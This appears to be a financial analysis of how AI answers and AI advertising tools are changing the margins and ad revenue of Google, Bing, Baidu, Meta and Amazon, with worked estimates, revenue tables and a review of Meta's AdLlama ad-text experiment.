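Google's margin improved because its least profitable kind of advertising, ads on partner sites, shrank from 15% of its advertising revenue in 2022 to 9% in early 2026. Google was probably not paying less for its place on phones and browsers. If partner sites keep about 70% of the revenue from the ads they show, Google's payments on all its other ads rose slightly, from about 14% of those ads' revenue to 15%. The improvement therefore has little to do with the cost of an AI answer.

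### Fines and the first sign of a fall

Excluding fines, Google Services' margin fell from about 42.5% in the third quarter of 2025 to at most 41.7% in the third quarter of 2026. The reported margin rose from 38.5% to 40.7% because the fines were larger in 2025. In the 2025 quarter, Alphabet took a $3.5 billion charge for a European Commission fine over its advertising technology. In the 2026 quarter, Rijo reports, the charge was $1.0 billion, for two fines under the European Union's Digital Markets Act.

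Without the fines, then, the margin fell by between 0.8 and 1.8 points in a year, depending on whether Google Services bore the 2026 charge. (Google also paid a $5.2 billion fine over Android in 2026, but it had taken that charge years before, so the payment reduced cash and not profit.)

Rising depreciation could explain much of the fall. Alphabet's depreciation grew 49% in a year to $8.4 billion in the third quarter, rising from 5.5% of revenue to 6.6%. If Google Services bore a share proportional to its revenue, this lowered its margin by about 1.1 percentage points. Slower growth in search revenue would have lowered the margin too, since many of Google's costs are fixed.

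Alphabet does not report what it spends on AI answers, so these estimates use the earlier assumption that 40% of 5 trillion yearly searches carry a summary. At a tenth of a cent each, the summaries would cost $2 billion a year, about 0.5% of Google Services' revenue at its mid-2026 rate. At 0.55 cents, the list price of a short summary from Claude Sonnet 5.5, they would cost about 3% of revenue. At two cents, the figure that worried analysts in 2023, they would cost $40 billion, more than 10% of revenue. AI Mode's longer answers would add to these costs.

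The fall in inference cost is therefore the main reason the margin didn't collapse, and Google was still cutting that cost in 2026. Pichai said in April that the cost of core AI responses had fallen by more than 30% since Google moved AI Overviews and AI Mode to Gemini 3. Google also kept its costs down by leaving the summary off most searches.

### Costs that the segment margin hides

Alphabet charges the cost of developing its general-purpose AI models to the company as a whole. In the second quarter of 2023, it also moved its Brain research team from Google Services to the central group now called Google DeepMind. Google Services can therefore use Gemini in every search without bearing the full cost of developing it.

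A harsh test is to charge Google Services with every cost that Alphabet reports outside Google Services and Google Cloud. The resulting margin is Alphabet's total operating income minus Cloud's, divided by Google Services' revenue.

| Period | Google Services margin | Margin after all costs outside Google Services and Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 32.6% | 30.3% |
| 2023 | 35.2% | 30.3% |
| 2024 | 39.8% | 34.9% |
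| 2025 | 40.7% | 33.6% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 45.3% | 36.9% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 42–44% (estimate) | 33.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 40.7% | 30.6% |

By the third quarter of 2026, almost all of the improvement since 2022 had gone. The test is unfair to search because the extra costs include Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, and models that Cloud sells to other businesses. Alphabet told investors that a rise in Waymo's valuation had added a $2.1 billion charge for staff shares in the fourth quarter of 2025. The true margin, including a fair share of AI development, is between the two columns. Even the lower column doesn't show search becoming less profitable than it was before AI answers, but it fell so steeply during 2026 that it would be risky to rule out margins falling "forever".

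### Bing's small gains

The second half of the prediction required Microsoft to win searches from Google, and early signs were modest. In July, Search Engine Journal (2023) reported that Bing's search volume was growing and that users had held more than a billion chat sessions, but that weak ad spending was holding back revenue. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Bing Ads Revenues Up 10%* (2023) reported that Microsoft's search and news advertising revenue, excluding traffic acquisition costs, grew by 10% in the last quarter before the launch. A year later, it was growing by 8%.

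Oreskovic (2023), writing in Fortune that October, called Bing "still a bit player". Nadella had just testified in the US antitrust case against Google that the deals making Google the default search engine on phones and browsers kept rivals out. Oreskovic read the testimony as an admission that better AI was not enough to overcome those deals. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023) reported that Nadella later explained his challenge to Google as "exuberance".

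Statcounter put Bing's share of the world's searches at around 4% for much of 2025, about a point more than at the launch. Microsoft's search and news advertising revenue grew by $2.3 billion, from $11.6 billion in the year to June 2022 to $13.9 billion in the year to June 2025. This appears to support the $2 billion estimate.

Over the same three years, Google's search revenue grew 29%, from about $162 billion to $208 billion, while Microsoft's grew 20%. Microsoft's share of their combined revenue fell from 6.7% to 6.2%. The categories don't match exactly, because Microsoft's includes ads beside news and Google's includes ads in Maps and Gmail. Still, Microsoft seems to have gained a percentage point of searches without gaining any share of revenue, so most of its extra revenue came from growth in the overall market.

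Microsoft's growth then picked up for a while. Its search and news advertising revenue, excluding payments to partners, rose by about 20% in the year to June 2025, helped by Bing, its Edge browser and a deal with an outside partner. Growth slowed to 16% in the third quarter of 2025 and 10% in the fourth. Google's search revenue grew by 17% in the fourth quarter, again faster than Microsoft's.

### Ads in Copilot

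On a call the day Microsoft launched Bing's chat feature, Phil Ockenden, the finance chief for its Windows and search businesses, predicted that users might see fewer ads but that each would be worth more to advertisers. Microsoft renamed the feature Copilot in late 2023 and shows ads in it, usually below the answer.

In 2025, Microsoft's advertising business said that ads in Copilot had a 73% higher click rate than ads in traditional search, and that people who clicked were 16% more likely to go on to buy or sign up. Microsoft sells these ads and chose the comparison. The figures may well be accurate and still be weak evidence about revenue, because they leave out conversations without an ad, as does Google's comparison of product listings in AI Mode.

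Suppose ordinary search shows 80 ads per 100 queries and people click on 2% of them, for a total of 1.6 clicks. If Copilot shows only 20 ads per 100 queries, it gets 0.7 clicks even with a click rate 73% higher. Advertisers would have to pay more than twice as much per click for Copilot to earn the same revenue per query. Microsoft could earn even less per query while raising its click rate further if it showed ads only to people about to buy something.

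The figures are still useful to advertisers, since a higher click rate may mean that Copilot matches ads to people well. An investor would need to compare Copilot's advertising revenue per conversation with the revenue the same people used to generate through Bing.

### Holding a margin on less revenue per query

Google's margin could stay near 40% even if AI Mode lowered its average revenue per query. Suppose a search earns 5 cents, of which 1 cent goes to partners and 2 cents to other costs, leaving a 40% margin. Revenue per query then falls by 10% to 4.5 cents, and payments to partners fall with it to 0.9 cents. Most of the other costs are for engineers, offices and equipment, so suppose the total of these other costs stays the same however many queries people make.

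| Added AI cost per query (illustrative) | Margin if queries don't grow | Margin if queries grow by 15% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 41% |
| 0.1 cents | 33% | 39% |
| 1 cent | 13% | 19% |

If queries grow by 15% and AI answers are cheap, the margin barely changes and total profit rises by about 1%. The same growth doesn't make up for the cost of expensive answers. Nadella's forecast would have been reasonable if AI answers had stayed as expensive as they were in early 2023 and Google had needed one for every search.

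The margin can also hold steady while revenue and profit fall. If query volume stayed flat, revenue per query fell by 10% and Google cut its other costs by 10%, the margin would still be 40%, but profit would be 10% lower. The margin series therefore can't show whether AI answers are displacing more valuable searches.

Nadella was right that Google had far more to lose, and it has paid to defend its position. Alphabet's sales and marketing costs rose 23% in the first quarter of 2026, mainly because of marketing for the Gemini app and search. But he overestimated how long answers would stay expensive and how readily people would switch from Google to Bing. A smaller competitor gains little from its advantage on each query if it wins few queries.

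Most of Google's 2026 spending on AI has not yet reduced its margin. In the third quarter, Alphabet's capital expenditure was six times its depreciation, so annual depreciation will keep rising even if Alphabet stops increasing its spending.

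## Baidu: AI answers and falling search advertising

Baidu, China's leading search company, put AI answers on most of its results pages and lost more than a third of its advertising revenue in two years, while Google's search revenue kept growing. Robin Li co-founded Baidu in Beijing in 2000. It has had no comparable foreign rival since Google withdrew its search service from mainland China in 2010. Baidu auctions search ads much as Google does and also sells ads in its phone app's feed of articles and videos. Its 2025 revenue was 129.1 billion yuan ($18.5 billion), including revenue from iQIYI, a video streaming company it controls. The advertising figures below exclude iQIYI.

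### Advertising revenue since 2024

Baidu reports its advertising revenue as "online marketing services". The figures are in billions of yuan, with the change from a year earlier in brackets.

| Online marketing revenue | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 17.0 (+3%) | 19.2 (−2%) | 18.8 (−4%) | 17.9 (−7%) |
| 2025 | 16.0 (−6%) | 16.2 (−15%) | 15.3 (−18%) | 15.1 (−16%) |
| 2026 | 12.6 (−22%) | 13.1 (−19%) | 11.9 (−22%) | |

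These figures come from Baidu's quarterly results, including those published in May (Baidu, 2026) and August (Baidu, 2026). 中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026) gives the third-quarter figure. Revenue fell by 37% between the third quarters of 2024 and 2026.

Baidu changed how it reported revenue during the decline. In November 2025, it began publishing an "AI-native view" of its revenue alongside the old figures. Baidu's *Announcement of the Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026) divided all revenue outside iQIYI into AI-powered business, "legacy business" (mostly traditional ads) and others. Baidu also began comparing each quarter mainly with the previous one rather than with the same quarter a year earlier, which drew less attention to the 16% annual fall in advertising.

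Advertising revenue is still comparable across these changes, because legacy business and "AI-native marketing services", Baidu's newer kind of advertising, add up to almost exactly the online marketing total. In the third quarter of 2026, they were 9.4 billion and 2.4 billion yuan, against a total of 11.9 billion.

Baidu's cloud figures are less reliable to compare over time. Quartr's *Baidu (BIDU) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2025) gives cloud revenue of 6.2 billion yuan for the third quarter of 2025, but revenue in Baidu's newer and narrower category, "AI Cloud Infra", was only 4.2 billion. Revenue in the narrower category grew 94% to 8.2 billion a year later. Comparing that 8.2 billion with the older 6.2 billion figure would give growth of only 32%.

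### AI answers first, ads later

Baidu told investors that 22% of its mobile results pages contained AI-generated content in January 2025, 35% in April, 64% in July and about 70% in October. These figures count pages with any AI-generated content, so they aren't directly comparable with the share of Google searches that get an AI Overview. Baidu's advertising revenue fell 6% year on year in the first quarter of 2025 and 18% in the third.

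Baidu's managers themselves linked AI answers to falling search advertising. In its second-quarter results, released in August, Baidu (2025) described "near-term pressure" on advertising as it "intensified the AI transformation" of search. Executives said at the time that their tests of ads in AI results were still at an early stage.

More than a year later, Baidu was still putting users' experience ahead of short-term revenue while it rebuilt search. 凤凰网财经's *千亿市值互联网巨头，股价跌回五年前* (2026) lists this as one of Baidu's three reasons for the drop in AI-native marketing in the third quarter of 2026, along with a difficult economy and changing competition. Baidu did not say when it expected advertising to stop falling.

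快马财媒's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026) applies the last reason to all of Baidu's advertising. It argues that an AI answer at the top of the page takes clicks from the paid links below, but it provides no click data. Agarwal and Sen detected no such effect in their experiment on Google, but Google had kept its ads on the page and mostly put summaries on questions that already attracted few ad clicks. If Baidu lost revenue mainly because it chose to show fewer ads, it could recover some by showing more, though users might object, and they now have other places to ask.

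### What replaced the lost revenue

AI-native marketing consists mainly of agents, which are chatbots that answer potential customers' questions on the advertiser's behalf, and digital humans, which are computer-generated presenters that often sell goods in live video streams. Revenue from these services quadrupled from 2.4 billion yuan in 2024 to 9.8 billion in 2025, and Baidu described them as a second growth curve. Growth slowed to 36% in the first quarter of 2026 and to zero in the second, and revenue fell by 15% in the third.

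| Quarterly revenue, billion yuan | Q3 2024 (estimate) | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older advertising | 18.0 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| AI-native marketing | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.2 | 4.2 | 8.2 |

The 2024 figures are estimates calculated from the growth rates that Baidu reported for 2025. Over the two years, quarterly revenue from older advertising fell by 8.6 billion yuan and quarterly revenue from AI-native marketing rose by 1.6 billion, so the new ads replaced less than a fifth of the lost revenue. Some of that gain may have come from advertisers who moved existing budgets into a new format.

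Cloud infrastructure, which means renting out computing power and access to AI models, replaced far more of the lost revenue. Its quarterly revenue grew by 5.0 billion yuan over the two years, equal to 73% of the fall in total advertising. In the latest year alone, it grew by 4.0 billion while advertising fell by 3.4 billion. But this revenue comes from businesses that want chips and models, not from AI answers, and those businesses would presumably have wanted them even if Baidu hadn't changed its search page. Revenue from Baidu's AI applications, such as the document library Wenku and the storage service Drive, was flat at 2.6 billion yuan, even though a much larger share of their users had taken up the AI features.

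Baidu's other revenue grew by 3.7 billion yuan in the latest year, more than the 3.4 billion of advertising revenue it lost, but appears to have replaced only about a quarter of the lost gross profit. According to 快马财媒, Baidu's search advertising has long had a gross margin above 70%. At 70%, the lost advertising would have produced about 2.4 billion yuan of gross profit. 凤凰网财经 reports that the gross margin of the whole business outside iQIYI fell from 47.3% to 39.4%, which implies that gross profit fell by about 1.8 billion yuan. Other revenue therefore made up about 0.6 billion. Cloud may have done somewhat better than other revenue as a whole, because part of the extra cost was for acquiring traffic, but Baidu doesn't publish its cloud profit.

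Baidu also has to spend on its cloud business before earning revenue from it. Its capital expenditure outside iQIYI was 7.3 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, while its operations generated 2.6 billion yuan of cash. Its bank loans roughly doubled in nine months to 51 billion yuan. Baidu can afford this for some time because it holds 277 billion yuan of cash and investments, but investors are less patient. The day after the results, its Hong Kong shares closed at a five-year low that valued the company at HK$194 billion, or about 170 billion yuan, well below its cash and investments before subtracting debt.

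### The 2025 write-down

In the third quarter of 2025, Baidu wrote down its long-lived assets by 16.2 billion yuan, or $2.3 billion. A company takes this kind of charge, called an impairment, when it no longer expects assets to earn back the value recorded in its accounts. Without the charge, Baidu would have reported a profit instead of a net loss of 11.2 billion yuan. iTiger's *Baidu Reports Q3 Net Loss of 11.2 Billion Yuan* reports that the charge covered outdated infrastructure, and that Baidu's finance chief, Haijian He, described the write-down as a way to adapt the company's assets to high-end AI computing.

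Baidu had already paid for the equipment, so the write-down cost it no cash that quarter. But the write-down was very large relative to the company's remaining fixed assets, which were worth 26.3 billion yuan at the end of the year. Evidently, some of the equipment had lost value faster than Baidu had depreciated it, a risk that also applies to American companies' data centres.

The write-down also makes Baidu's later profits look better, because the company no longer depreciates the value it wrote off. If the equipment had four years of use left, that depreciation would have been about 1 billion yuan a quarter. Baidu's adjusted operating profit outside iQIYI was 1.7 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, 24% lower than a year earlier. With the depreciation included, it would have been about 0.7 billion.

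Besides old machines, a weaker advertising forecast could have contributed to the write-down, although Baidu has not said that it did. Baidu attributed the charge to its "Core asset group", and the US accounting rules it follows require a company to test such a group against the cash it expects the group to generate.

### Weak demand and rival platforms

Smaller marketing budgets are a common explanation for Baidu's falling advertising revenue, but they were probably not the main cause in 2025. Most other Chinese companies that sell advertising and publish figures did not suffer that year. Outlook Business attributes Baidu's weak second quarter of 2026 to budget cuts caused by poor consumer spending and the long slump in Chinese property.

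| Advertising revenue, change from a year earlier | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | −6% | −15% | −18% |
| Tencent (owner of the messaging app WeChat) | +20% | +20% | +21% |
| Kuaishou (short video) | +8% | +13% | +14% |
| Bilibili (video) | +20% | +20% | +23% |
| Weibo (microblogging) | 0% | +2% | −6% |

Tencent's advertising revenue was more than twice Baidu's in the third quarter of 2025, so its growth is good evidence about the market. Of the other companies compared, only Weibo's ad revenue fell, and its year-earlier quarter had included the Paris Olympics. Chinese companies were spending more on online ads in 2025, so a general lack of demand can't explain Baidu's 18% fall. But demand could have worsened in 2026, and Baidu may depend more than Tencent does on the kinds of business that the property slump hurt.

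The comparison fits a shift in advertising towards video and social apps that began well before AI answers. Tencent was still adding ads to its short videos, and Kuaishou and Bilibili can show an ad to someone who hasn't searched for anything. The table omits two of Baidu's most important competitors, ByteDance and Xiaohongshu, because they are private and don't publish quarterly accounts. ByteDance owns the video app Douyin and the chatbot Doubao, and Xiaohongshu runs a social app where many young people look for restaurants, travel tips and product reviews. If advertisers also moved to these two companies, the table understates how far Baidu fell behind.

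Free chatbots compete with Baidu more directly, because they answer the same questions. Doubao had 419 million monthly users in September 2026, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Tencent's Yuanbao, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile cited by 快马财媒. The monthly users of Baidu's app fell from 708 million to 604 million in the year to that month. These figures don't show how much of that decline came from people switching to Doubao, because many people use several apps and the figures don't track individuals across them.

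The app's user numbers are more useful for timing. In September 2025, they were still 1% higher than a year earlier.

| Third quarter | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online marketing revenue, billion yuan | 18.8 | 15.3 | 11.9 |
| App users in September | about 701 million | 708 million | 604 million |
| Revenue per app user, yuan | 26.8 | 21.6 | 19.7 |
| Change in revenue per app user | | −19% | −9% |

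Baidu lost advertising revenue in the first year without losing app users. In the second year, the loss of users accounted for well over half of the fall in revenue. Revenue per app user is a rough measure because Baidu also sells ads outside the app, and someone who opens the app once a month but otherwise uses Doubao still counts as a user. Even so, people abandoning Baidu altogether can't explain the fall in advertising revenue in 2025.

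### How much the AI answers explain

Before AI answers spread to most pages, Baidu's advertising revenue was already falling by 6% or 7% a year. If it had kept falling by 7%, it would have been 17.5 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025 instead of 15.3 billion. The 2.2 billion difference, about an eighth of the expected revenue, is roughly the most that the AI answers could have directly cost Baidu in that quarter.

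On the same trend, advertising revenue would have been 16.3 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, and the shortfall had grown to 4.4 billion. The drop in app users accounts for roughly 2 billion of that, leaving a little over 2 billion, about the same as a year earlier. That would make sense if the AI answers reduced revenue mostly while Baidu was extending them from 22% of pages to 70%. By this estimate, they explain at most about a third of the 6.9 billion yuan of quarterly advertising revenue that Baidu lost in two years. The older decline and the loss of users explain the rest.

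The true effect could well be smaller. DeepSeek's chatbot became hugely popular in China in January 2025, so people started taking questions to chatbots in the same months that Baidu was changing its results pages. Many of them would have kept the Baidu app but searched less on it, and the shortfall includes those lost searches. The effect could also be larger, because about a fifth of Baidu's pages already had AI content in late 2024 and the 7% trend may include some early damage.

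If the ceiling is right, and Baidu lost an eighth of its revenue as AI content spread to another 48% of pages, then those pages earned about a quarter less than before, assuming they had been average pages. Google, by contrast, says that searches with AI Overviews earn about as much as those without.

Baidu might still have been right to add AI answers, because some of its remaining users would have left without them. If the answers reduce advertising revenue per user by an eighth, Baidu breaks even on advertising revenue when an eighth of its current users, about 75 million people, would have left without them. That is plausible, since Baidu lost 104 million users in a year even with the answers in place, but the calculation doesn't include the cost of producing the answers.

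## Meta and Amazon: AI that supports the ads they already sell

Google and Baidu put AI answers on pages that carry ads, and those answers can draw attention away from the ads. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, mostly uses AI in its ad business to choose which ad to show and to help advertisers write it. Someone scrolling through Instagram hasn't asked a question, so no AI answer can make the ads unnecessary. If AI picks better ads, the same space is worth more to advertisers. Amazon also uses AI this way, but its shopping assistant can replace the search pages where sellers pay to appear.

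### How a better guess raises the price of an ad

Meta sells ad space by auction, as Google does, but usually without a search that shows what the person wants. An advertiser chooses a goal, such as a purchase, and sets how much it would pay for each one. Meta multiplies that amount by the estimated chance that a particular person will buy after seeing the ad, adjusts for the ad's quality, and shows the ad with the highest total.

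Suppose a shoe shop will pay $20 for a sale. If one in 2,000 people who see its ad buys shoes, showing the ad once is worth 1 cent to the shop. If a better model targets the ad so that one in 1,000 buys, each showing is worth 2 cents. Other advertisers' ads become more valuable in the same way, so the auction price rises even though nobody sees more ads. Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* attributes most of the 10% rise in Meta's ad prices in the third quarter of 2025 to better ad performance.

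AI also gives Meta more ad space to sell, because better recommendations keep people scrolling. According to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), time spent on Instagram grew by at least 10% in a year, largely because of better recommendations. Even Meta's biggest single improvement to the ranking of Reels, its short videos, raised the number of Instagram sessions by only 0.15%.

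### Finding candidate ads

Meta has too many ads to run its best model on each one before a page loads. A first stage, called retrieval, therefore uses less computation to pick a short list of candidates, and a more computationally demanding model ranks them. If retrieval leaves out the best ad, the ranking model can't select it.

*LLM Retrieval for Stable and Predictable Ad Recommendations* (Sunkara, Karuppusamy and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Meta used a language model for the first stage. The model reads the text of each ad and lists what the ad is about, such as the product type and brand. The system links ads whose lists overlap, and can then follow those links from a few ads to similar ones that older methods would have missed.

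The researchers added this method to the existing ones in a live test on a large, unnamed ad system. Their main measure of the value of the ads delivered rose by 0.45% in the segment they tested. Meta's advertising revenue was running at about $252 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so a 0.45% gain across the whole business would be worth about $1.1 billion a year.

The method also made results steadier. The researchers copied ads with one small change, and the method reduced the gap in conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants) between the copies by 8.6%. Advertisers dislike seeing results jump because they changed a word, and this matters more when AI can write dozens of nearly identical versions of an ad.

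By mid-2026, Meta was using what it calls a Generative Recommender for ad retrieval. The model considers the ads and the person's preferences together to predict the best match, instead of scoring every possible ad separately. Meta told investors about "notable improvements" but gave no overall figure. In early pilots that used language models to understand users' preferences, one type of conversion on Instagram rose by 1%.

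### Predicting clicks and purchases

The ranking stage estimates how likely a person is to click on each candidate ad and to buy. Meta's models learn from the order in which people did things, such as watching posts and clicking ads. Someone who has just watched three camping videos may be a good prospect for a tent ad, even if they have never clicked on one.

The largest gain Meta has reported comes from this stage. In the second quarter of 2026, it said that new models of users' interests, combined with a large ranking model called GEM, had raised ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3% and conversions by 15.7%. If conversions rose by nearly twice as much as clicks, the models were finding people who were more likely to buy as well as to click. But Meta didn't say what it compared the new models with, how long the test lasted or how many of Facebook's ads it covered.

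### The AdLlama experiment

Meta has published much better evidence about automatic ad writing. Since November 2023, it has offered advertisers a tool that suggests new versions of the text they type. Advertisers can accept, edit or ignore the suggestions and run up to five versions of an ad. Meta's system then shows the best-performing versions more often.

The first models behind the tool learned to imitate a set of well-written ads. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) used click data to train a new model, AdLlama. Advertisers had often tested several texts for the same ad, with the same picture and audience, so the researchers could compare pairs of texts by clicks per showing. They used these pairs to train a second model to score ad texts, then trained AdLlama to write texts that scored well, with penalties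 for long texts and for straying too far from the original model.

The experiment ran from 16 February to 25 April 2024 and covered 34,849 US advertisers. Meta randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or the latest imitation model. Both were built on the same small open model, the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, so they differed mainly in their training. The researchers compared results on Facebook's mobile feed for ads meant to prompt an immediate action, such as a click or a purchase.

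| Per advertiser, over ten weeks | Imitation model | AdLlama | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks per showing | about 3.1% | about 3.3% | +6.7% |
| Versions of ad text created | 16.8 | 19.9 | +18.5% |
| Ads created | | | no significant change |
| Times ads were shown | | | no significant change |

The gain in click rate is statistically significant, but given the standard error, it could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 13%. The increase in the number of ad versions is much more certain, and Jiang and colleagues take it as a sign that advertisers liked AdLlama's suggestions better. The extra versions may also explain part of the gain in clicks, since they gave Meta's system more ads to choose from.

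The experiment compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much better AI-written ads perform than ads written by people. It also measured clicks, which Jiang and colleagues call a proxy for purchases, because purchases are too rare to measure well. It is still strong evidence that a different way of training can improve ads, because it was randomised, involved real advertisers spending their own money, and was far larger than most studies of AI at work.

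### From a test to total revenue

The 6.7% gain from AdLlama and the 15.7% gain from the new ranking models don't translate into equal increases in Meta's revenue, because the advertiser benefits first. A shop with a budget of $1,000 a month that starts getting more sales from its ads still pays Meta $1,000. Meta gains only when the shop raises its budget or its bids, which may take months and depends on whether the shop has more stock to sell. In the AdLlama test, Meta showed the advertisers' ads no more often than before, so it had no extra showings to charge for.

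Advertisers also compete with one another. If Meta's tool improves one shoe shop's ad text, that shop may win customers from another shop on Facebook. Once both shops have the tool, some of that advantage disappears, because most people still need only one pair of running shoes. A test that gives the tool to only some advertisers can therefore overstate the benefit of giving it to all of them.

Gains from separate tests can't simply be added together. Each test compares a new model with whatever Meta was using at the time, often on one app or one kind of ad, and two improvements may lead advertisers to the same customers. Companies are also more likely to tell investors about tests that went well.

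Meta's accounts suggest that much of the gain does not become revenue. The 15.7% rise in conversions on Facebook is larger than the 12% rise in Meta's average price per ad that quarter, and Meta attributed part of that price increase to a better economy and exchange rates. The comparison is rough because growth in countries where ads sell for less, and in newer parts of Meta's apps, held the average price down.

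Meta's figures on the use of its AI tools are even weaker evidence. Over 9 million small businesses use at least one of its tools for making ads. Ad spending through Advantage+, which automates whole campaigns, reached an annualised run rate of $75 billion in the second quarter, nearly a third of Meta's ad revenue. But most of those advertisers were presumably buying ads from Meta already, so the $75 billion doesn't measure how much revenue the tools added.

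### More ads at higher prices

Meta's advertising has grown quickly, whatever AI contributed. The table below takes ad revenue for 2025 from PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* and for the third quarter of 2026 from EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026).

| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads shown, change from a year earlier | +14% | +14% | +10% |
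| Average price per ad, change from a year earlier | +10% | +12% | +14% |
| Ad revenue | $50.1 billion | $59.4 billion | $63.1 billion |
| Change in ad revenue from a year earlier | +26% | +27% | +26% |
| Operating margin | 40% | 31% | 20% |
| Margin without large legal and severance charges | 40% | 37% | 35% |

Meta's total revenue grew by 24% in the fourth quarter of 2025 (Meta, January 2026) and by 33% in the first quarter of 2026 (Meta, April 2026). Its operating margin was about 41% in both quarters.

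Meta's ad prices rose by 14% in the quarter in which Google's cost per click rose by 4%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Google charges for clicks and Meta's average covers every ad it shows. Meta's ad volume also rose. Better ad selection should raise both prices and volume, but a strong economy would too. EconoTimes notes that Meta said AI had helped but didn't specify how much of the increase in revenue came from it.

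Meta's operating margin fell to 20%, mostly because of a $9.9 billion charge for a settlement with US states over teenagers' mental health. Total revenue was $64.6 billion and operating income was $13.0 billion (Meta, 2026). Without the charge, operating income would have been $22.9 billion, up 11% from a year earlier, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). The margin would still have fallen by about five points in a year, because other costs rose by 36%. An ad business growing at 26% would normally become more profitable, so Meta must be spending heavily, either on something else or to achieve that growth.

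### Ad systems and frontier models

Meta's accounts do not show which of these it is, because the company reports only two segments. Reality Labs sells headsets and smart glasses and lost $4.1 billion in the third quarter. Family of Apps includes everything from Instagram's ads to WhatsApp, and presumably most of the cost of Meta's AI models and its assistant, Meta AI. *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that Family of Apps made an operating profit of $17.1 billion after the settlement.

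In its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) reported that research and development costs had risen by 67% in a year to $21.7 billion. This increase made up well over half of the $15 billion rise in total costs. The finance chief, Susan Li, said much of the growth in pay came from technical staff, "particularly AI talent", and also cited spending on AI tokens from other companies. The cost of revenue, which includes much of the expense of running the apps, rose by only 33%, not much faster than revenue. The squeeze on profit therefore comes mainly from developing products and models, not from serving ads.

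Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that a "substantial amount" of its computing power goes to training models so that Meta can be a leading AI lab. Meta divides the rest between its existing business and new products and has given no percentages.

It is easier to set an upper limit on Meta's direct revenue from the new products. Its Family of Apps segment took in about $1.1 billion from sources other than ads in the third quarter. Even if all of that had come from AI, it would have equalled about 3% of the quarter's $34.9 billion in capital expenditure. Most of this non-ad revenue has come from businesses that pay to send WhatsApp messages and from subscriptions, only some of which include AI features.

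The published research suggests that Meta could get many of its advertising gains without a frontier model. AdLlama has 7 billion weights, and Sunkara and colleagues evaluated their retrieval method with an open Llama 3 model that has 8 billion. Both models are tiny by 2026 standards. Meta connects its frontier work to advertising by saying that its Muse models, built by the new Meta Superintelligence Labs, now help classify videos and make images for advertisers. Li also said that Meta was short of computing power even for profitable uses in its existing business. Li's claim and the research findings may both be right, since an ad system can need many chips without needing the most capable model.

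At the third-quarter rate, 1% more ad revenue is worth about $2.5 billion a year to Meta. Suppose Meta spends $140 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, the middle of its forecast, and the assets last five years on average. If a third of the money goes to ads and recommendations, depreciation on that third is about $9.3 billion a year, and Meta would need about 3.7% more ad revenue to cover it. Covering depreciation on the whole $140 billion would take an increase of about 11%, before electricity and staff, and each further year of spending on that scale would require a similar additional gain. Meta's advertising can plausibly justify the spending on ads and recommendations, but the full $140 billion also depends on products that had barely begun to earn money.

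### A $95 billion share sale

By autumn 2026, Meta's advertising no longer produced enough cash to pay for its investment. Free cash flow, the cash from operations minus capital expenditure, fell to −$2.1 billion in the third quarter from $10.6 billion a year earlier. It had not been negative in more than a decade, according to KSL's *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI expansion*, a reprint of a Reuters report.

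On 26 October, five days after those results, Meta announced plans to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, mainly to pay for AI infrastructure. It offered about $35 billion at once, made up of $22.5 billion of ordinary shares and $12.5 billion of securities tied to preferred stock that later converts into ordinary shares (TechSpot, *Meta plans $95 billion stock offering to fuel AI spending*, 2026). Meta plans to sell up to $60 billion more on the open market after a new class of shares starts trading, which it expects in early 2027. It created that class the week before the announcement (Hoffman, *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*, 2026). The new shares carry no votes, so Meta can raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control.

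The full $95 billion would pay for about two-thirds of Meta's capital expenditure in 2026. Meta has also committed to about $825 billion of future spending, mostly on data centres, AI infrastructure and cloud computing, according to KSL. It had $82 billion in cash and securities and $81 billion of long-term debt at the end of September, so it was not short of money then, but it was preparing for several years in which ad revenue alone might not cover its spending.

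The chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom expressed interest in buying up to $5 billion of the shares between them. Some of that money would probably return to them as payment for chips, so their interest is weak evidence that the investment will pay off.

### Amazon's assistant and its sponsored products

Amazon also sells advertising, which brought in about $69 billion in 2025, up 22% from the year before. Much of that comes from sponsored products, which are listings that sellers bid to have shown on Amazon's search pages. Amazon gives these sellers AI tools for making pictures and videos, which support its existing ads much as Meta's tools do.

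Amazon's shopping assistant, however, could reduce its advertising revenue, the same risk Google faces with AI Mode. Amazon introduced the assistant, Rufus, in the United States in February 2024. Shoppers can ask it which coffee machine is easiest to clean, or have it compare two models, and it answers from product pages, customer reviews and other sources. A shopper who would have scrolled past a dozen sponsored coffee machines may see three recommendations instead.

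Amazon is better protected than Google because it also earns money when people buy. It takes a commission from outside sellers, 15% of the price in many categories, and charges many of them for storage and delivery. An assistant that shows fewer ads can still pay for itself if it leads enough people to buy.

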